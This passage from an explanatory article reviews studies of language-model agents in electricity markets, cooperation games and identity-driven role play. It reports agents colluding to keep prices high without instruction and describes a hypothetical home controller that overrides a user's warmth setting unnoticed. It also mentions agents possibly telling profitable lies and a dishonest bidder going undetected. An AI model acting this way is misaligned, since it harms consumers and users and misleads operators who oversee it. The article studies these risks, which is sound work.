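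High profits alone don't prove collusion, since a congested power line can also raise prices. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou therefore apply three further tests:

- When one generator starts to compete aggressively, do the others cut their prices for a while and then return to the old level?
- Do prices fall if the agents have short memories and hardly care about future profits?
- Could a generator gain at first by undercutting the others, but lose once they respond?

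In some cases the agents kept profits above the competitive level and showed these signs of collusion without being told to collude. In others, profits were high without clear signs of collusion. The researchers adapted their grid from one that others had designed to make strong collusion possible, so the results show that agents can collude but not how often they would. Four generators can also influence one another far more easily than thousands of households can, unless most of the households use controllers from the same few companies.

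### Which rules get selfish agents to cooperate

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) tested six language models, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, in the prisoner's dilemma and three similar games. The researchers told each agent to maximise its own points. They ran every match-up three times, for a total of more than 50,000 decisions, then estimated what would happen if users gradually switched to the models that scored best.

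In the table, 0% means that everyone defects and 100% that everyone cooperates.

| Rule added to the game | Share of the possible gain | After users switch to better models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Partners change, but each player's record is visible | 23–32% | Not tested |
| The same players meet repeatedly | 59% | 99% |
| Players may hand their choice to a mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Players may agree on payments for certain actions | 80% | 100% |

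Tewolde and colleagues prove that each of these rules can support full cooperation in equilibrium, so theory gives no reason to expect such large differences between them. The rule with changing partners is the closest to ordinary traffic, and it worked worst. Showing agents more of their partners' history made it even less effective.

In Ao and Wu's model, cooperators do worse because selfish players exploit them. Here the better-scoring AI models cooperated more, because the rules rewarded cooperation.

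A *mediator* is a third party that chooses for players who delegate to it, following a publicly known plan. In the prisoner's dilemma, it can cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. Delegating is then never worse for a player than choosing directly, whatever the other player does. Even so, GPT-4o and a small Qwen model often failed to delegate.

Tewolde and colleagues mention navigation as an application, since a shared system could route every driver who lets it. On Pigou's roads, such a system could have drivers take turns on the fast road, so that trips averaged 45 minutes. But a driver who refused could take the fast road every day and need only 30 minutes. To deter her, the system would have to send everyone down the fast road whenever anyone refused. That threat is believable between two players but not in a city, where a single stubborn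 driver could add 15 minutes to everyone's average trip.

### When an agent's values aren't its user's

The game-theoretic models so far assume that an agent pursues the goal its user gives it. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (Manoranjan and Gaikwad, 2026) tests what happens when an agent also has an identity. Four agents played an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a citizen, and each chose between a green action and a polluting or passive one. The researchers used four small open language models: two Qwen models, one Llama and one Mistral. They varied whether agents got a description of their character and whether agents saw the payoffs, and ran each of 53 scenarios five times under every condition.

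In 12 scenarios, the payoffs favoured pollution and inaction, so the equilibrium was bad for everyone. Agents with a character description almost never reached it, even when they could see the payoffs. When agents could see the payoffs but had no character description, the two Qwen models reached it in 65% and 90% of runs, while Llama and Mistral never did.

Manoranjan and Gaikwad conclude that removing the character descriptions makes some models follow the payoffs. The other 41 scenarios, where the green outcome was an equilibrium, make this less clear. Without a character description, the larger Qwen model reached an equilibrium in 96% of runs when the payoffs were hidden, but in only 17% when they were visible. An agent that followed the payoffs should have reached an equilibrium more often when it could see them.

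A few words in a prompt might affect an agent's behaviour more than the ethics setting its user chose. If a company's prompt describes its controller as a responsible energy citizen, the controller might turn down the heating of a user who had asked it to put warmth first. The user might never notice, and the operator could mistake the controller's behaviour for altruism and wrongly conclude that the household didn't mind the cold.

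An agent's apparent altruism can also change during a game. In a game where two firms choose how much to produce, Yao and colleagues estimated the weight that one agent gave to the other's profit, which works like an altruism level. It rose from 0.4 in the second round to 1 by the fifth. In a test of how games end, the weight fell to 0.6 in the ninth round and to zero in the tenth and last. The agent stopped giving weight to the other's profit when there were no later rounds to protect, which looks more like strategy than the built-in sense of fairness that Yao and colleagues think these agents have. Either way, a user who had set an altruism level of 0.5 would not have got it for most of the game.

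### How far these games are from real infrastructure

Most of the language-model games had between two and ten players, and the largest had 50. The researchers usually wrote the payoffs or the rules for calculating them into the prompt, but few real households could state theirs. Only the electricity market game included the physical limits of a grid, and none of the experiments included faulty sensors or a blocked road. Many used small or outdated models. Better models might avoid some of the mistakes, but they might also be better at finding profitable lies.

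A grid may also never need a language model to choose charging times, since ordinary scheduling software can do that. Yao and colleagues note that most language models will play the best response if the prompt tells them to. But controllers that all respond to yesterday's prices could still crowd into the same hours, like the agents that changed roads every morning.

Ezaki and colleagues recommend testing whole populations of agents, treating every message to them as an intervention and reporting who ends up worse off. An operator following this advice would need to simulate a new tariff or traffic alert with the mix of agents its users have, include some human participants, and repeat the test when the software changes. Albayaydh and Zhao's two models came from the same family and won the same auctions, so an operator that checked only who won would not have noticed a switch from the honest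 bidder to the other.
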